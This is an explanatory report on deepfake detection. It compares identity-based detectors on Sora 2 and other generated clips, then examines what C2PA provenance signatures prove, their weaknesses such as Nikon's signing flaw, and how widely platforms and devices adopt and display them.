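| POI-Forensics | Identity | 41.7% | 43.8% | 72.2% | 52.6% |

B-Free, a detector of generated images, did best of the 21 detectors that use no reference set. Another of the 21, AVAD, looks for mismatches between sound and picture. It scored 8.3%, meaning that it rated Sora's clip as more genuine than the real one in more than nine out of ten comparisons.

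Each AUC is based on only 12 real and 12 fake clips per person, so chance affects it a lot. A detector that guessed at random would average between about 36% and 64% over the three people in 19 tests out of 20. The true range is wider, because the real clips for each person come from only four videos. POI-Forensics' score is therefore indistinguishable from guessing. ExposeAnyone's score is clearly not due to guessing, though it could easily change with three other people.

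One identity method transferred very well to Sora 2, an older one transferred fairly well, and a third, POI-Forensics, failed. Comparing a video with a known person is evidently not enough to make a detector robust to new generators. The two methods that worked reduce the face to geometric measurements, while POI-Forensics compares images of the face and the sound of the voice. Sora 2 may copy appearance and voice better than movement, which would fit these results, but three detectors and three people are too few to establish it.

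Other tests of the older methods gave mixed results. Boo and colleagues found the same order on FaceForensics++, where ID-Reveal scored 81.3% and POI-Forensics 51.3%. But on the four older collections that Shiohara and colleagues used, POI-Forensics averaged 77.1% and ID-Reveal 70.2%. The same method can also score very differently on the same collection. ID-Reveal scored 60.4% on DF-TIMIT in Shiohara and colleagues' test and 97.6% in the MOTIF test. The teams prepared the data separately, and Shiohara and colleagues used only the harder, higher-quality fakes and six reference clips of about four seconds each. This 37-point difference is a good reason not to rely on a single published score for an identity detector.

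It is also unclear what ExposeAnyone detected in the Sora clips. It may have found that the speaker did not move like Altman, or that the speaker did not move quite like any real person. The second would be an artifact, and might disappear in the next version of Sora. Testing on real footage of impersonators would help separate the two explanations, because a detector that rejects a good impersonator must be responding to identity. Agarwal and colleagues used comedians in this way in 2019.

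The artifact detectors had never been trained on Sora's output, and the DF26 experiments suggest that some would improve if they were. ExposeAnyone had the practical advantage of needing no examples of that output, so it could have worked on the day Sora was released for anyone already enrolled.

Still images show a similar split. Lin and colleagues tested VIPGuard on images of 22 people. On images from GPT-4o, it scored an AUC of 89.0%, while two older identity methods scored 45.3% and 58.6%. The older methods scored 66% to 89% on face swaps, so they did worse on faces generated from scratch. The best artifact detector came close to VIPGuard on the GPT-4o images, with 83.6%. VIPGuard was also trained partly on fakes of the same 22 people, made with other programs, so its score doesn't come only from learning their real faces.

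### How much reference footage they need

Shiohara and colleagues also varied the length of the reference footage from 15 seconds to two minutes, on a collection of face swaps. ExposeAnyone did better than ID-Reveal at every length, and better than POI-Forensics at every length except 15 seconds, where POI-Forensics could not run because it needs at least two videos. Longer footage helped ExposeAnyone a lot and the other two only slightly. ExposeAnyone scored 93.5% with all eight clips, which total about two minutes, a small fraction of the hours of speech that Agarwal and colleagues collected for each politician.

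The number of separate reference recordings may matter more than their total length. When Affatato and colleagues gave CUPID ten reference videos instead of one, taking a single frame from each, its AUC rose by 11 points on FakeAVCeleb and 7 on DeepSpeak. Taking more frames from the same videos made little difference. CUPID does not average out lighting or make-up in its reference set, so it benefits from videos recorded on different days. For a method like this, ten short clips from different occasions should help more than one long interview.

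### Can a generator copy how a person moves?

Many identity checks rely on movement because generators have copied it less well than faces. Hao Li, who helped to develop the 2019 detector for American politicians, thought forgers would probably manage to copy movement eventually. In June 2019, MIT Technology Review's *A new deepfake detection tool should keep world leaders safe—for now* reported his view that they would get round the detector by studying earlier footage of a person and generating that person's movements and habits, though he thought this would be particularly difficult.

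When Boháček and Farid added hand gestures to the signals a detector could use, Lyu commented that no generator had yet produced realistic human hands (University at Buffalo, *Siwei Lyu quoted about new deepfake detector*). Current video models do generate hands, but a gesture can look believable without being one that Volodymyr Zelenskyy would make.

Researchers are now building the kind of generator that Li described. *Talk Like You* (2026) presents a system that animates a photograph to match a speech recording and can also take a reference video of the person talking. It learns habits such as how wide someone opens their mouth to say "bus" or how far they purse their lips for "food". According to the paper, many earlier generators learn average movements from their training data and so make everyone talk in much the same way, which supports the old premise as a description of those generators.

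*Talk Like You* uses a score called PLAD to measure how well a habit has carried over. A program measures how far the mouth is open, widened and pursed in every frame, counts how often each value occurs, and compares the counts for two clips. In an invented example, a woman's mouth is nearly closed in 50% of frames, half open in 30% and wide open in 20%, and the figures for a generated clip are 60%, 30% and 10%. The smaller figures in each pair add up to 90 and the larger ones to 110, so the similarity is 90/110, or 0.82, on a scale where identical counts give 1.

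The paper reports a significant improvement over earlier generators in imitating habits. That is a step towards what Li predicted, but PLAD is a narrow measure. It ignores the order of movements and treats opening, widening and pursing separately. A generator could score well without reproducing, for example, the link between raised eyebrows and a tilted head that the 2019 detector relied on.

This is less reassuring for MOTIF and ExposeAnyone, which seem to depend mostly on a person's typical facial geometry or usual range of expressions. A generator of this kind learns to copy something close to that usual range.

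Developers more often report face similarity, which is a poor guide to movement. *ID-LoRA* (2026), which presents a method for personalising face and voice together, examined the clips from several systems that most resembled the person shown. On one benchmark, a system that produced no speech-driven movement scored 0.927 for similarity, while ID-LoRA, whose clips showed the most lip movement, scored 0.832. A nearly motionless face stays close to the reference picture, so a high similarity score may mean only that the generator has hardly animated the face.

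ExposeAnyone learns these habits from a few genuine videos. A video generator could probably learn the same habits from public footage, so the defender keeps an advantage only with recordings that a forger doesn't have, such as private footage that the protected person supplied.

The Sora 2 test suggests that a leading generator did not copy movement well enough to evade ExposeAnyone, even through Cameo, its feature for personalised video. Unless Cameo counts, the published tests of MOTIF and ExposeAnyone include no generator designed to copy speaking habits. A better test would run one detector, unchanged, on two sets of fakes of the same people, one ordinary and one made to copy their speaking habits. The premise that generators cannot copy how a person moves was right about the systems of 2019 and seems mostly right about Sora 2, but there is no known reason why it should stay true.

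### Hard cases

The fake video of David Taylor-Robinson, posted on TikTok, was a lip-sync over a genuine lecture. The closest available test is on DeepSpeak's compressed lip-sync fakes, where MOTIF had an AUC of 71.5%. If scores for real and fake videos follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC catches about 20% of fakes when it wrongly flags 5% of real videos. RealForensics, the best artifact detector on those clips, would catch about 40%. A voice comparison might help if the forger cloned the speech. The original lecture, which Full Fact found, is much stronger evidence than any of these scores.

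A person-of-interest detector can't distinguish an authorised avatar from an unauthorised one. Suppose a company's chief executive approves a generated video of herself giving the annual results in Japanese. A detector that works properly should reject it because it isn't a recording of her, but that doesn't help an employee who wants to know whether she approved it. All three people in the Sora 2 test had likewise chosen to let others generate videos of them.

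Avatar fingerprinting comes closer to what the employee needs, at least if the executive's own movements drive the avatar. Chapariniya and colleagues tested their method on 35 people who were not in its training data. Using clips of about two and a half seconds, it distinguished avatars driven by their owners from avatars driven by others with an AUC of 87.7%. Clips twice as long raised the AUC to 89.1%, while a single frame gave only 61.0%, so most of the information is in the movement. The method scored 83% to 87% on generators it had not trained on. However, all three generators in the test predate diffusion models, and a newer one that smoothed out the driver's habits of movement would remove the signal.

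A genuine speech with a false caption should pass every identity check, and passing might make the caption more convincing. MOTIF starts from a claim that a video shows a certain person, so it could catch a caption that names the wrong speaker. But it has no information about when or where the speech took place, or what the speaker said just before the clip begins, so a ten-year-old speech about an earlier war would pass as easily as one from yesterday.

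People with no public footage can still enrol by supplying their own. In a test with a single real photograph of each person, VIPGuard's AUC ranged from 71.0% to 89.7%, depending on the collection and the face-swap program. But setting a threshold takes more material than computing a score. Shiohara and colleagues used eight extra videos for each person's threshold, and MOTIF needs several to estimate how much someone varies. A person with only one or two videos would have to rely on a threshold tuned to other people, and CUPID lost about five points of balanced accuracy that way. Victims of sexual deepfakes may not think of enrolling until a fake is already circulating. If they supplied recordings then, the detector could only help them dispute the fake after others had seen it.

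Illness and age can change how a person looks and moves. A stroke can weaken one side of the mouth, and Parkinson's disease often makes a face less expressive. Such changes should make detectors reject more genuine videos, but the tests described here do not follow people through them, so the size of the problem is unknown. If a president's similarity score falls by two of their own standard deviations after a stroke, a genuine address gets a *z* of −2. A detector with a threshold of −1.28, which corresponds to a 10% false-alarm rate, would reject it.

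The detector would then flag a real video as fake just when people were already speculating about the president's health. New reference recordings would solve this, but a sick president may not have made any, and an investigator can't add the disputed address to the reference set without assuming it is genuine.

Finally, an identity detector has nothing to compare when a generated video shows an explosion or a crowd of strangers. It has the same problem with the text-to-video clips in DF26, because their invented speakers match nobody's reference set. Someone checking such a video has to look for artifacts, a record of where the file came from, or evidence outside the file, such as footage from other cameras at the scene.

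## What a C2PA signature proves

A signed provenance record can accompany a picture of an explosion as easily as a portrait, because checking it doesn't involve recognising anyone. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the standard for these records. Its steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. Wersényi and Koech (2026) write in *Content Credentials* that this approach shifts the burden of proof from media consumers to producers. Honest producers add evidence when they create or edit a file, so nobody has to search the pixels for signs of generation afterwards.

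### The parts of a manifest

The smallest part of a manifest is an assertion, a single statement about the file. It might give the camera model, include a thumbnail of the picture or record that somebody cropped it. One assertion contains a hash of the file, a short number computed from its bytes that changes completely if even one byte changes. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (2026), allows three hash functions. SHA-256 produces the shortest hash, at 256 bits, and an altered file would match it by chance about once in 10⁷⁷ tries. The calculation skips the part of the file that holds the manifest, since a manifest can't contain a hash of itself.

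The claim lists the assertions, with a hash of each. The camera or program that makes the manifest signs the claim with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This one signature can therefore reveal changes to the file, the assertions or the claim. If someone changes a pixel, the file no longer matches the hash stored in an assertion. If they update that hash, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if they update the claim, the signature fails.

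The public key comes in a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms whose key it is. Each checking program has a trust list of acceptable authorities. The list has to include those C2PA has approved, but operators can add others, so two programs may give different results for the same file. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if its signature and dates are in order, and "trusted" only if its certificate also leads back to an authority on the trust list. The difference matters because anyone can create a key and a certificate in any name. Below, "valid signature" means one that is also trusted.

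A time-stamping authority can add its own signature to prove that the manifest's signature existed by a certain date. Without a time-stamp, a manifest stops being valid when the signer's certificate expires or its issuer revokes it.

When a program makes a new file from an old one, the old file becomes an "ingredient". The program should copy the ingredient's manifests into the new file and add its own, which becomes the active manifest.

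### One photograph from camera to website

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a film crew at the left edge. The photographer crops out the crew in an editing program and sends the result to a news site, which re-encodes it so that it loads faster. As in the standard example in the 2025 version of C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the camera records a thumbnail, a hash and some information about itself, then signs the claim and embeds the manifest in the JPEG file.

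| Stage | Records in the file | What a checker finds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera original | Camera's manifest | Signature valid, file matches |
| Crop | Editor's manifest and the camera's | Both signatures valid, file matches the editor's record |
| Re-encoded, records removed | None | Nothing to check |
| Re-encoded, old records left in | Editor's manifest and the camera's | Both signatures valid, file does not match |
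| Re-encoded, then signed by the site | Site's manifest and both earlier ones | All signatures valid, file matches the site's record |

After the crop, the checker can confirm that nobody has altered the camera's record, but it can't check the camera's hash against the original file, because the viewer doesn't have that file. The viewer has to trust the editing program's record of how the two pictures are related. If the program had also removed a person from the street without recording it, both signatures would still be valid. The camera's thumbnail offers some protection, since it shows roughly what the camera captured. A viewer who opened the earlier record would see the film crew in the thumbnail.

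If the site's software discards the records when it re-encodes a picture, the picture looks to a checker like one that nobody ever signed. If the software leaves the old records in place, the check fails just as it would if someone had replaced a face. IPTC (2026), a technical standards body for the news industry, acknowledges that checking tools can't distinguish malicious changes from innocent ones. The chain continues only if the site signs the re-encoded picture, and a site that makes several sizes of each picture has to sign every size.

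LinkedIn reads the C2PA record and displays a small "cr" symbol on the picture, but the copy it shows doesn't contain the record. Viewers can't check the signature themselves, so they have to trust LinkedIn's report that the picture was signed.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid C2PA signature on a matching file shows that something with access to the signing key signed this record for these exact bytes. With a time-stamp, it also shows that the signature existed by a certain date.

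A C2PA signature usually identifies a tool, such as an editing program, and not the person who used it. According to IPTC, C2PA's current rules let only hardware and software products sign manifests, and a publisher that wants to be named adds a separate identity assertion with a second certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for checking these second certificates, but it doesn't judge the quality or truth of their journalism when it lists them.

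C2PA attributes only the "created" assertions in a record to the signer. The signing program received the others, called "gathered" assertions, from elsewhere. A caption that the photographer typed in is gathered, so the signature shows only that the caption was in the record when the program signed it. If the camera writes GPS coordinates into the file's ordinary metadata and the hash covers them, a checker can tell whether anyone changed them after signing, but the signer doesn't assert that they are right.

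A valid signature also doesn't show that the scene was real. The flood might have been staged for the film, and the camera would still sign the picture. It doesn't show that the people in the picture agreed to be photographed, or that the person in a generated video approved it. It doesn't show that a file is free of generated content either, because OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach signed records to their generators' output. Those records disclose the use of AI, so a viewer has to read the record, not just check that one exists.

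A missing signature doesn't show that a file is fake. IPTC hopes that the absence of a record will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. How much it suggests depends on how many real files have records. Finding no record multiplies the odds that a file is fake by

(1 − share of fakes with a record) / (1 − share of real files with a record).

If 2% of real files and no fakes have C2PA records, a missing record multiplies the odds that a file is fake by only 1.02. If 95% of real files had them, the factor would be 20. But even then, if one upload in a thousand were fake, about 2% of the files without a record would be fake. The rest would be real files from older phones or from sites that had removed the record.

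### A signed photograph of a screen

A photograph can carry a valid C2PA signature and still mislead. Suppose someone displays a generated picture of a politician taking a bribe on a good screen and photographs it with a signing camera. The camera's key is genuine, the certificate is on the trust list and the file matches its hash. Every statement in the record may also be true, since the camera did take this photograph at this time. The viewer's only mistake is to conclude that the politician was in front of the lens.

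C2PA's check therefore works as designed even when the picture is misleading. The specification allows an assertion containing a depth map, which records how far away each part of the scene is. This could help reveal a photograph of a screen, because the screen would appear flat, but so would a poster or document in a genuine photograph. The checker would also need a depth map from a depth sensor, which many cameras lack.

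This case also limits the premise that signing doesn't depend on the quality of the generator. A crude fake and a perfect one would both get a valid signature, but viewers will probably notice that something is off in the crude one. With the perfect one, they have only the signature to go by, and it makes the fake more believable. As generators improve, a camera's signature becomes weaker evidence that the event happened, unless the camera can also verify that it recorded a real scene.

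### The Nikon Z6III

The other weaknesses are in the devices that sign, the private keys inside them and the certificates issued for those keys. A camera's owner physically holds its private key and may have a reason to misuse it, whereas a website's private key is normally kept on a guarded server.

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera, the company's first product with the feature. It was mainly for media organisations and others whose work requires a high level of trust. Horshack, a Nikon Rumors contributor, soon showed that the camera could sign images it should not have. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to a customer email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability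 exposed* reports that Nikon then announced it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued.

A Nikon Z6 III produced a signed file that was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated picture, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nobody had broken the cryptography, and the signature was valid because it was made with a genuine Nikon key. The quality of the AI generator made no difference, since the camera would have signed a crude drawing too.

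Nikon could not immediately withdraw trust from cameras it had already certified. PetaPixel reported that the suspension stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until they next connected to Nikon's online service. Online checkers also continued to accept images from cameras whose certificates Nikon had revoked. PetaPixel and heise's *Photo news* both said Nikon couldn't solve the problem alone.

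Under C2PA's rules, a manifest isn't valid if the checker learns that the issuer has revoked the certificate. The checkers that people were using didn't apply this rule, although PetaPixel notes that C2PA's software toolkit already contained code to look up revocations. According to C2PA (2025), its specifications define how programs should create and verify credentials, but not how products implement the rules in practice. C2PA's conformance programme vets products before they appear on its trust list, which should catch careless implementations, but probably not a flaw that the examiners haven't thought of.

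Even when revocation works, it can't separate fraudulent files from honest ones, because the signatures don't show which are which. If an issuer revokes a camera's certificate from the day it discovers a flaw, files time-stamped before that day remain valid, including any fraudulent ones. If it backdates the revocation to the day the camera went on sale, the fraudulent files fail validation, but so does every honest photograph taken with the camera.

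### The signature algorithms and the warnings of late 2026

C2PA's January 2026 specification, version 2.3, permits signatures based on RSA or on elliptic curves (ECDSA and Ed25519), none of which is designed to resist a large quantum computer. The theoretical attack that Anthropic published on 30 November 2026 doesn't affect these signatures, because it concerns lattice cryptography, which is intended to replace them. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed separate discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), which might include those that C2PA permits. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a day later that the discovery was new and valid, but it declined to name the algorithms and stressed that there was no immediate threat (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat,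 separate from Anthropic research*).

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda infers from the US guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", though this is not an official statement. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) names both Ed25519 and P-256, the curve that C2PA recommends for the shortest of its ECDSA options. If the weakness let a forger calculate a camera's private key from its public key, the forger could sign as that camera without physical access to it. Valsorda thinks RSA and the larger curve P-384 might do as a stopgap. C2PA already permits both, so many signers could switch without waiting for a new standard, though cameras already sold may not be able to. The US guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA keys, while C2PA accepts keys as short as 2,048 bits.

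Older photographs could stay trusted after such a change. C2PA's trust lists can set an end date for a certificate authority, and checkers then accept its certificates only on signatures time-stamped before that date. A forger who calculated a key in 2027 could not then backdate a new signature to 2025, as long as the time-stamping authority's own signature was still secure. Photographs without a time-stamp would lose their trusted status.

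Better image generators don't weaken the mathematics behind a signature, but AI companies have now found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in everyday use. The US government's deadline for moving its most valuable systems to quantum-resistant signatures is 2031, and a camera bought today may well still be in use then.

### Finding a stripped manifest again

C2PA's durable credentials let a checker recover a manifest that has been removed from a picture. Before publishing the picture, its maker stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository and links it to the picture through a watermark carrying an identifier or through a fingerprint, a summary of the visible content that stays similar after resizing or re-encoding. If a site later strips the manifest, a checker can read the watermark or recompute the fingerprint and use it to find the copy in the repository.

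In the example of the flooded street, a reader who saves the re-encoded picture from the news site could recover the editor's manifest and, inside it, the camera's. The record can therefore be recovered even after it has been removed from the file. Recovery also helps with copies that even an honest publisher could not have signed, such as a reader's screenshot.

However, the recovered record gives weaker proof than the original signed file did. Its hash describes the file as it left the editor and won't match the re-encoded copy. The signature still proves that the editor signed the record, but only the watermark or fingerprint connects that record to this picture, and both are statistical. C2PA forbids using them in place of the hash, on the grounds that they serve a different purpose. A forger who changed one face in the crowd might leave the watermark readable, and the altered picture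 would then lead to a genuine record of the unaltered one. IPTC recommends storing a thumbnail in the repository so that people can compare it with the picture, which should expose a wrong match but might not reveal a small change.

IPTC warns that all current fingerprints and watermarks sometimes miss a match or find a false one. False matches become more of a problem as a repository grows. Suppose a fingerprint wrongly matches an unrelated picture once in a billion comparisons. In a repository of a million pictures, about one search in a thousand would return a wrong record. In a repository of a billion, each search would return one on average. A watermark avoids most false matches because it carries the identifier itself, but it must survive changes to the file.

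Durable credentials also depend on someone paying to keep the repository online, and on checkers knowing where to look. Most watermarking systems are proprietary because a published method is easier to reverse. Under C2PA's current rules, checkers query every registered watermarking system in turn. One proposed shortcut adds a second, open watermark that identifies which system to query. Adobe's TrustMark can serve as this second watermark, but IPTC notes that its openness makes it easy to reverse, so it protects only against accidental removal.

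## How much media carries provenance that survives

Recovering a lost record is useful only if somebody attached one in the first place. A viewer benefits from a C2PA record if a camera, editor or generator signed the file, the record survived until someone could check it, a platform or browser read it, and the viewer then saw the result. Some files drop out at each step. Here is an invented example with 1,000 photographs:

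| Step | Share that passes (invented) | Photographs left |
|---|---|---|
| A camera or program signs the file | 30% | 300 |
| The record survives editing and publication | 50% | 150 |
| The platform reads the record | 70% | 105 |
| The platform shows it to the viewer | 60% | 63 |

Each percentage counts only the photographs that passed the previous step, so multiplying the four gives the exact share that passes every step, 6.3%. If each step passed 90% of photographs, more than a third would still fail at some step. For half to get through, each step would have to pass about 84%. The final share can't exceed the smallest share in the chain, so if cameras sign 1% of photographs, at most 1% can pass all four steps, even with perfect preservation and display.

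### Cameras and phones that sign

Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to ship with C2PA signing, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Sony, Canon, Fujifilm and Panasonic now also have models that can sign. *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality* (Wondrasek, 2026), a consultancy's survey, reports that Nikon had still not restored its suspended service in early 2026. It also cites a warning from the software company Camera Bits that most cameras that sign photographs leave out a trusted time-stamp. Genuine, unaltered photographs in an archive could therefore fail verification a few years later, once their certificates have expired.

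People take far more pictures with phones than with professional cameras, and phone makers have chosen very different defaults. Google's Pixel 10 signs every photo taken with its own camera app. In Google's announcement of the feature, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) report that the app reached Assurance Level 2, the highest security rating in C2PA's conformance programme.

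Samsung, which sells many more phones than Google, signs only pictures that its AI tools have edited. A company representative told PetaPixel that a photo saved after a generative edit on the Galaxy S25 displays a notice that it contains AI-generated content and an icon that opens its edit history. PhoneArena reported that Samsung has since begun extending these records to older Galaxy phones. That will increase the number of signed files, but it won't help anyone prove that an unedited Galaxy photo is real, because such photos get no record.

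PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* argues that marking AI images is backward, because proving a photo real is much easier than proving one fake, and if all real photos carried records, nobody would need to mark AI images. The first claim seems right, but a missing record is only weak evidence that an image is fake until nearly every real photo has one. Marking AI images requires fewer companies to cooperate and is useful sooner, but it does nothing about generators that don't cooperate.

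### Apple's separate system

In September 2026, Apple announced Reference Image, its own alternative to C2PA. It is an optional mode on the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. Apple (2026) objects that C2PA-based systems attach their records after capture, when compromised software may already have changed the picture, and that the records can tie a photo to a particular device or person.

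When the photographer turns on Reference mode, the camera sensor restarts in a state where its own software can't alter the pixels. The sensor signs the raw data before the phone's operating system receives it. The phone also collects signed time tokens from Apple, on average every 15 minutes, and requests another after the shot. If the last token before a photo is stamped 14:00 and the next one 14:12, the photographer took it between those times. C2PA cameras that use their own clocks can't prove that a photo was taken within such a window.

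If the photographer chooses to "develop" the raw sensor data, Apple's servers check the signatures, apply the minimum processing needed to make a viewable image, and sign the result. Every Reference Image gets the same Apple signature, so an outsider can't tell whether two of them came from the same phone.

Sam Gregory directs the human rights group WITNESS, which has built tools for trustworthy photography since the early 2010s. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), he considers the feature the most reliable capture method so far, but notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. Developers raised the same concern in online discussions, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026).

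Reference Image makes individual signatures stronger but may not make signed photographs much more common, because people have to switch modes to use it. Somebody who suddenly sees a police officer hit a protester will probably start taking pictures without switching. Reference Image also gives platforms a second kind of record to support. iPhone owners can already compare a photo with its Reference Image on the phone, but Gregory writes that viewers made by other companies have only been promised so far.

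### AI generators and the conformance list

While OpenAI and Google sign their generators' output, Meta AI adds only a standard IPTC metadata field that marks the file as AI-generated. The field is unsigned, so anyone can change it without leaving evidence. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, pointed out that Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but does not seem to add C2PA records to its own generator's output.

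C2PA publishes a list of products that have passed its conformance programme. The list is a better guide to which products sign media than a company's announcement or coalition membership. Wondrasek describes a wide gap in early 2026 between claimed support and certified conformance.

Membership figures can be especially misleading. C2PA (2026) announced in February that more than 6,000 members and affiliates "have live applications of Content Credentials". A few weeks earlier, the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard, had given its total membership as "more than 6,000". If these are largely the same organisations, C2PA's statement would mean that nearly every member had a working product. It seems more likely that C2PA counted members as users. Even an accurate count of organisations wouldn't show what share of their pictures they sign.

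### What a crawl of news sites found

To measure how often signed images appear on the web, IPTC's Metawatch crawler downloads images, apparently nearly all from news sites, and checks each for a C2PA manifest. On 1 July 2026, it found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22%, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. If the images were independent, the uncertainty from chance alone would span about 0.12% to 0.36%. The true uncertainty is larger because all 15 came from eight sites, so the images aren't quite independent.

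Few of the 15 files are likely to be camera photographs. Six were signed with OpenAI's certificate, four with IPTC's, three with Adobe's and two with Canva's. Four of the 15 came from IPTC's website. Without OpenAI's and IPTC's files, five remain, or 0.07% of the sample. Metawatch lists no camera maker among the signers, although the Adobe files could contain an earlier camera record that it doesn't list. The other seven sites were smaller or regional publishers, including Kloop in Kyrgyzstan, Le Pays in Chad and *The Kathmandu Post*, and at least some were probably publishing AI illustrations rather than signed photojournalism.

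The share rose from 0.09% in May to 0.22% in mid-June and then stayed there. The number of images in the crawl grew by roughly a third in June, so the increase may come from new sites in the sample rather than from publishers adopting C2PA.

Of the 15 manifests, 13 were valid. One had an expired certificate, and another belonged to a file that had changed since signing, which IPTC says usually happens when a content delivery network re-encodes an image. So records that reach the web are mostly still valid, though 15 is a small sample.

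Metawatch checks only the published copy of an image. It can't distinguish a photograph that nobody signed from one whose record the newspaper's software removed, so its 0.22% combines the first two steps of the chain. Even a perfect reader would find no provenance record in 99.78% of the sampled images. Consistent with this, Wondrasek cites a Reuters Institute figure that fewer than 1% of news images and videos worldwide include C2PA metadata.

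Given these numbers, a missing record is almost no evidence that an image is fake. Even if all 15 signed images had been real photographs and fakes never carried records, a missing record would multiply the odds that an image is fake by only 1.002.

The share is probably lower for family photos and holiday videos, because most people have less reason than news publishers to prove their pictures are real. It should be higher for AI-generated images, because two of the largest generators sign their images by default.

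### What platforms read and show

In its first audit of how platforms treat AI-generated media, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. TikTok labelled only material from its own tool, while Google and Meta often failed to label the output of their own generators.

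For a second audit, in March 2026, Indicator made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. All of the platforms except Instagram had improved. IPTC (2026) then compared the results with the kind of metadata each generator uses, which explains most of the pattern:

| Platform | AI posts labelled | Responded to C2PA records? | Responded to the IPTC field? |
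|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Yes, from OpenAI and Google | No |
| Pinterest | 67% | Only from OpenAI | Yes |
| YouTube | About 50% | Yes, from OpenAI | No |
| TikTok | About 33% | Unclear | No |
| Instagram | 14% | No | Yes, on some images |

LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of Indicator's posts but missed different generators. LinkedIn labelled everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read Meta's field and OpenAI's records but missed Google's, because Google uses a more complex version of the C2PA format. Missing one of the three generators would explain the unlabelled third if Indicator posted about equal numbers from each.

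Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Assuming equal numbers from each generator, about 35 of the 105 came from the one made by Meta, Instagram's parent company. Instagram therefore labelled fewer than half of the images from Meta's generator, even if all 15 labelled images came from it.

Whether a file was labelled also depended on the device Indicator used to upload it. But YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled all of OpenAI's files, so provenance labelling can work very well when a company signs its files consistently and the platform supports that company's format.

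People disagree about why it so often fails. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. Hany Farid said that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms". Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, said there might be real technical obstacles but wanted the companies to name them. One obstacle, according to IPTC's analysis, is that OpenAI and Google use different versions of the same standard. IPTC suggests that every generator write both a C2PA record and the plain field, which would be an easy fix. Instagram's results seem harder to excuse, because Meta controls both the generator and the platform.

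Some platforms have changed how they detect or label AI content since March. According to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026*, a guide for advertisers, YouTube introduced automatic labels in May, and Meta began in June to use C2PA records to detect other companies' AI content. Instagram's 14% may be out of date.

TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July. In the announcement, C2PA (2026) reported that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials, watermarks and labels that creators added themselves, so it doesn't show how many files arrived with a C2PA record. It also doesn't count the AI videos that TikTok missed, which Indicator's audit found to be about two thirds.

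Viewers may ignore a label even when a platform shows one. Wondrasek reports that very few people interact with displayed credentials, but gives no figure.

### Reading a record and then discarding it

Most large social platforms remove C2PA metadata when they recompress an upload, even if they have just used it to label the upload, according to the marketing company Make Influence. LinkedIn is one example. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) also describes social media sites as routinely stripping manifests.

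Other platforms read records without telling viewers. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use C2PA data only for internal purposes. A platform can therefore support C2PA in three separate ways: reading a record, displaying what it found, or passing the record on. The evidence that platforms pass records on is the weakest of the three.

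Indicator's audits tested an easy case because Indicator made the files and posted them itself. Suppose somebody makes a video with OpenAI's generator and uploads it to YouTube, which reads the provenance record and labels the video. A second person then downloads YouTube's copy and posts it on LinkedIn. If YouTube removed the record, LinkedIn has nothing to read, even though it labelled every OpenAI file in the audit. Deceptive clips often spread through this kind of reposting, so the share that keeps a label in ordinary circulation is probably lower than the audit's figures. A watermark may survive the extra copy, and so may a stored record that the platform knows how to find.

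Preserving provenance is technically possible, at least on ordinary websites. Cloudflare, whose network delivers content for about 20% of the web, added an option in February 2025 to keep Content Credentials when it resizes or converts images, according to Wondrasek. Site owners have to turn it on, so the 20% is only the share of the web that could use the option. Metawatch's results suggest that few news sites have both signed images and a system that preserves their credentials.

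### A turning point or an overpromise?

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* calls 2025 a turning point. Its main examples are the Pixel 10, Sony's PXW-Z300 video camera and the launch of the conformance programme. It says cameras now create credentials at capture, professionals carry them through their workflows, and the credentials are "verified across platforms, and little by little, understood by end users".

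The RAND Corporation, an American think tank, was more sceptical in its June 2026 analysis, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*. According to Make Influence's summary, RAND argues that C2PA succeeds only if every participant, from capture to display, consistently follows the standard. This is the multiplication problem in the invented example. A company can fully support C2PA and still accomplish little if the next company in the chain discards the record.

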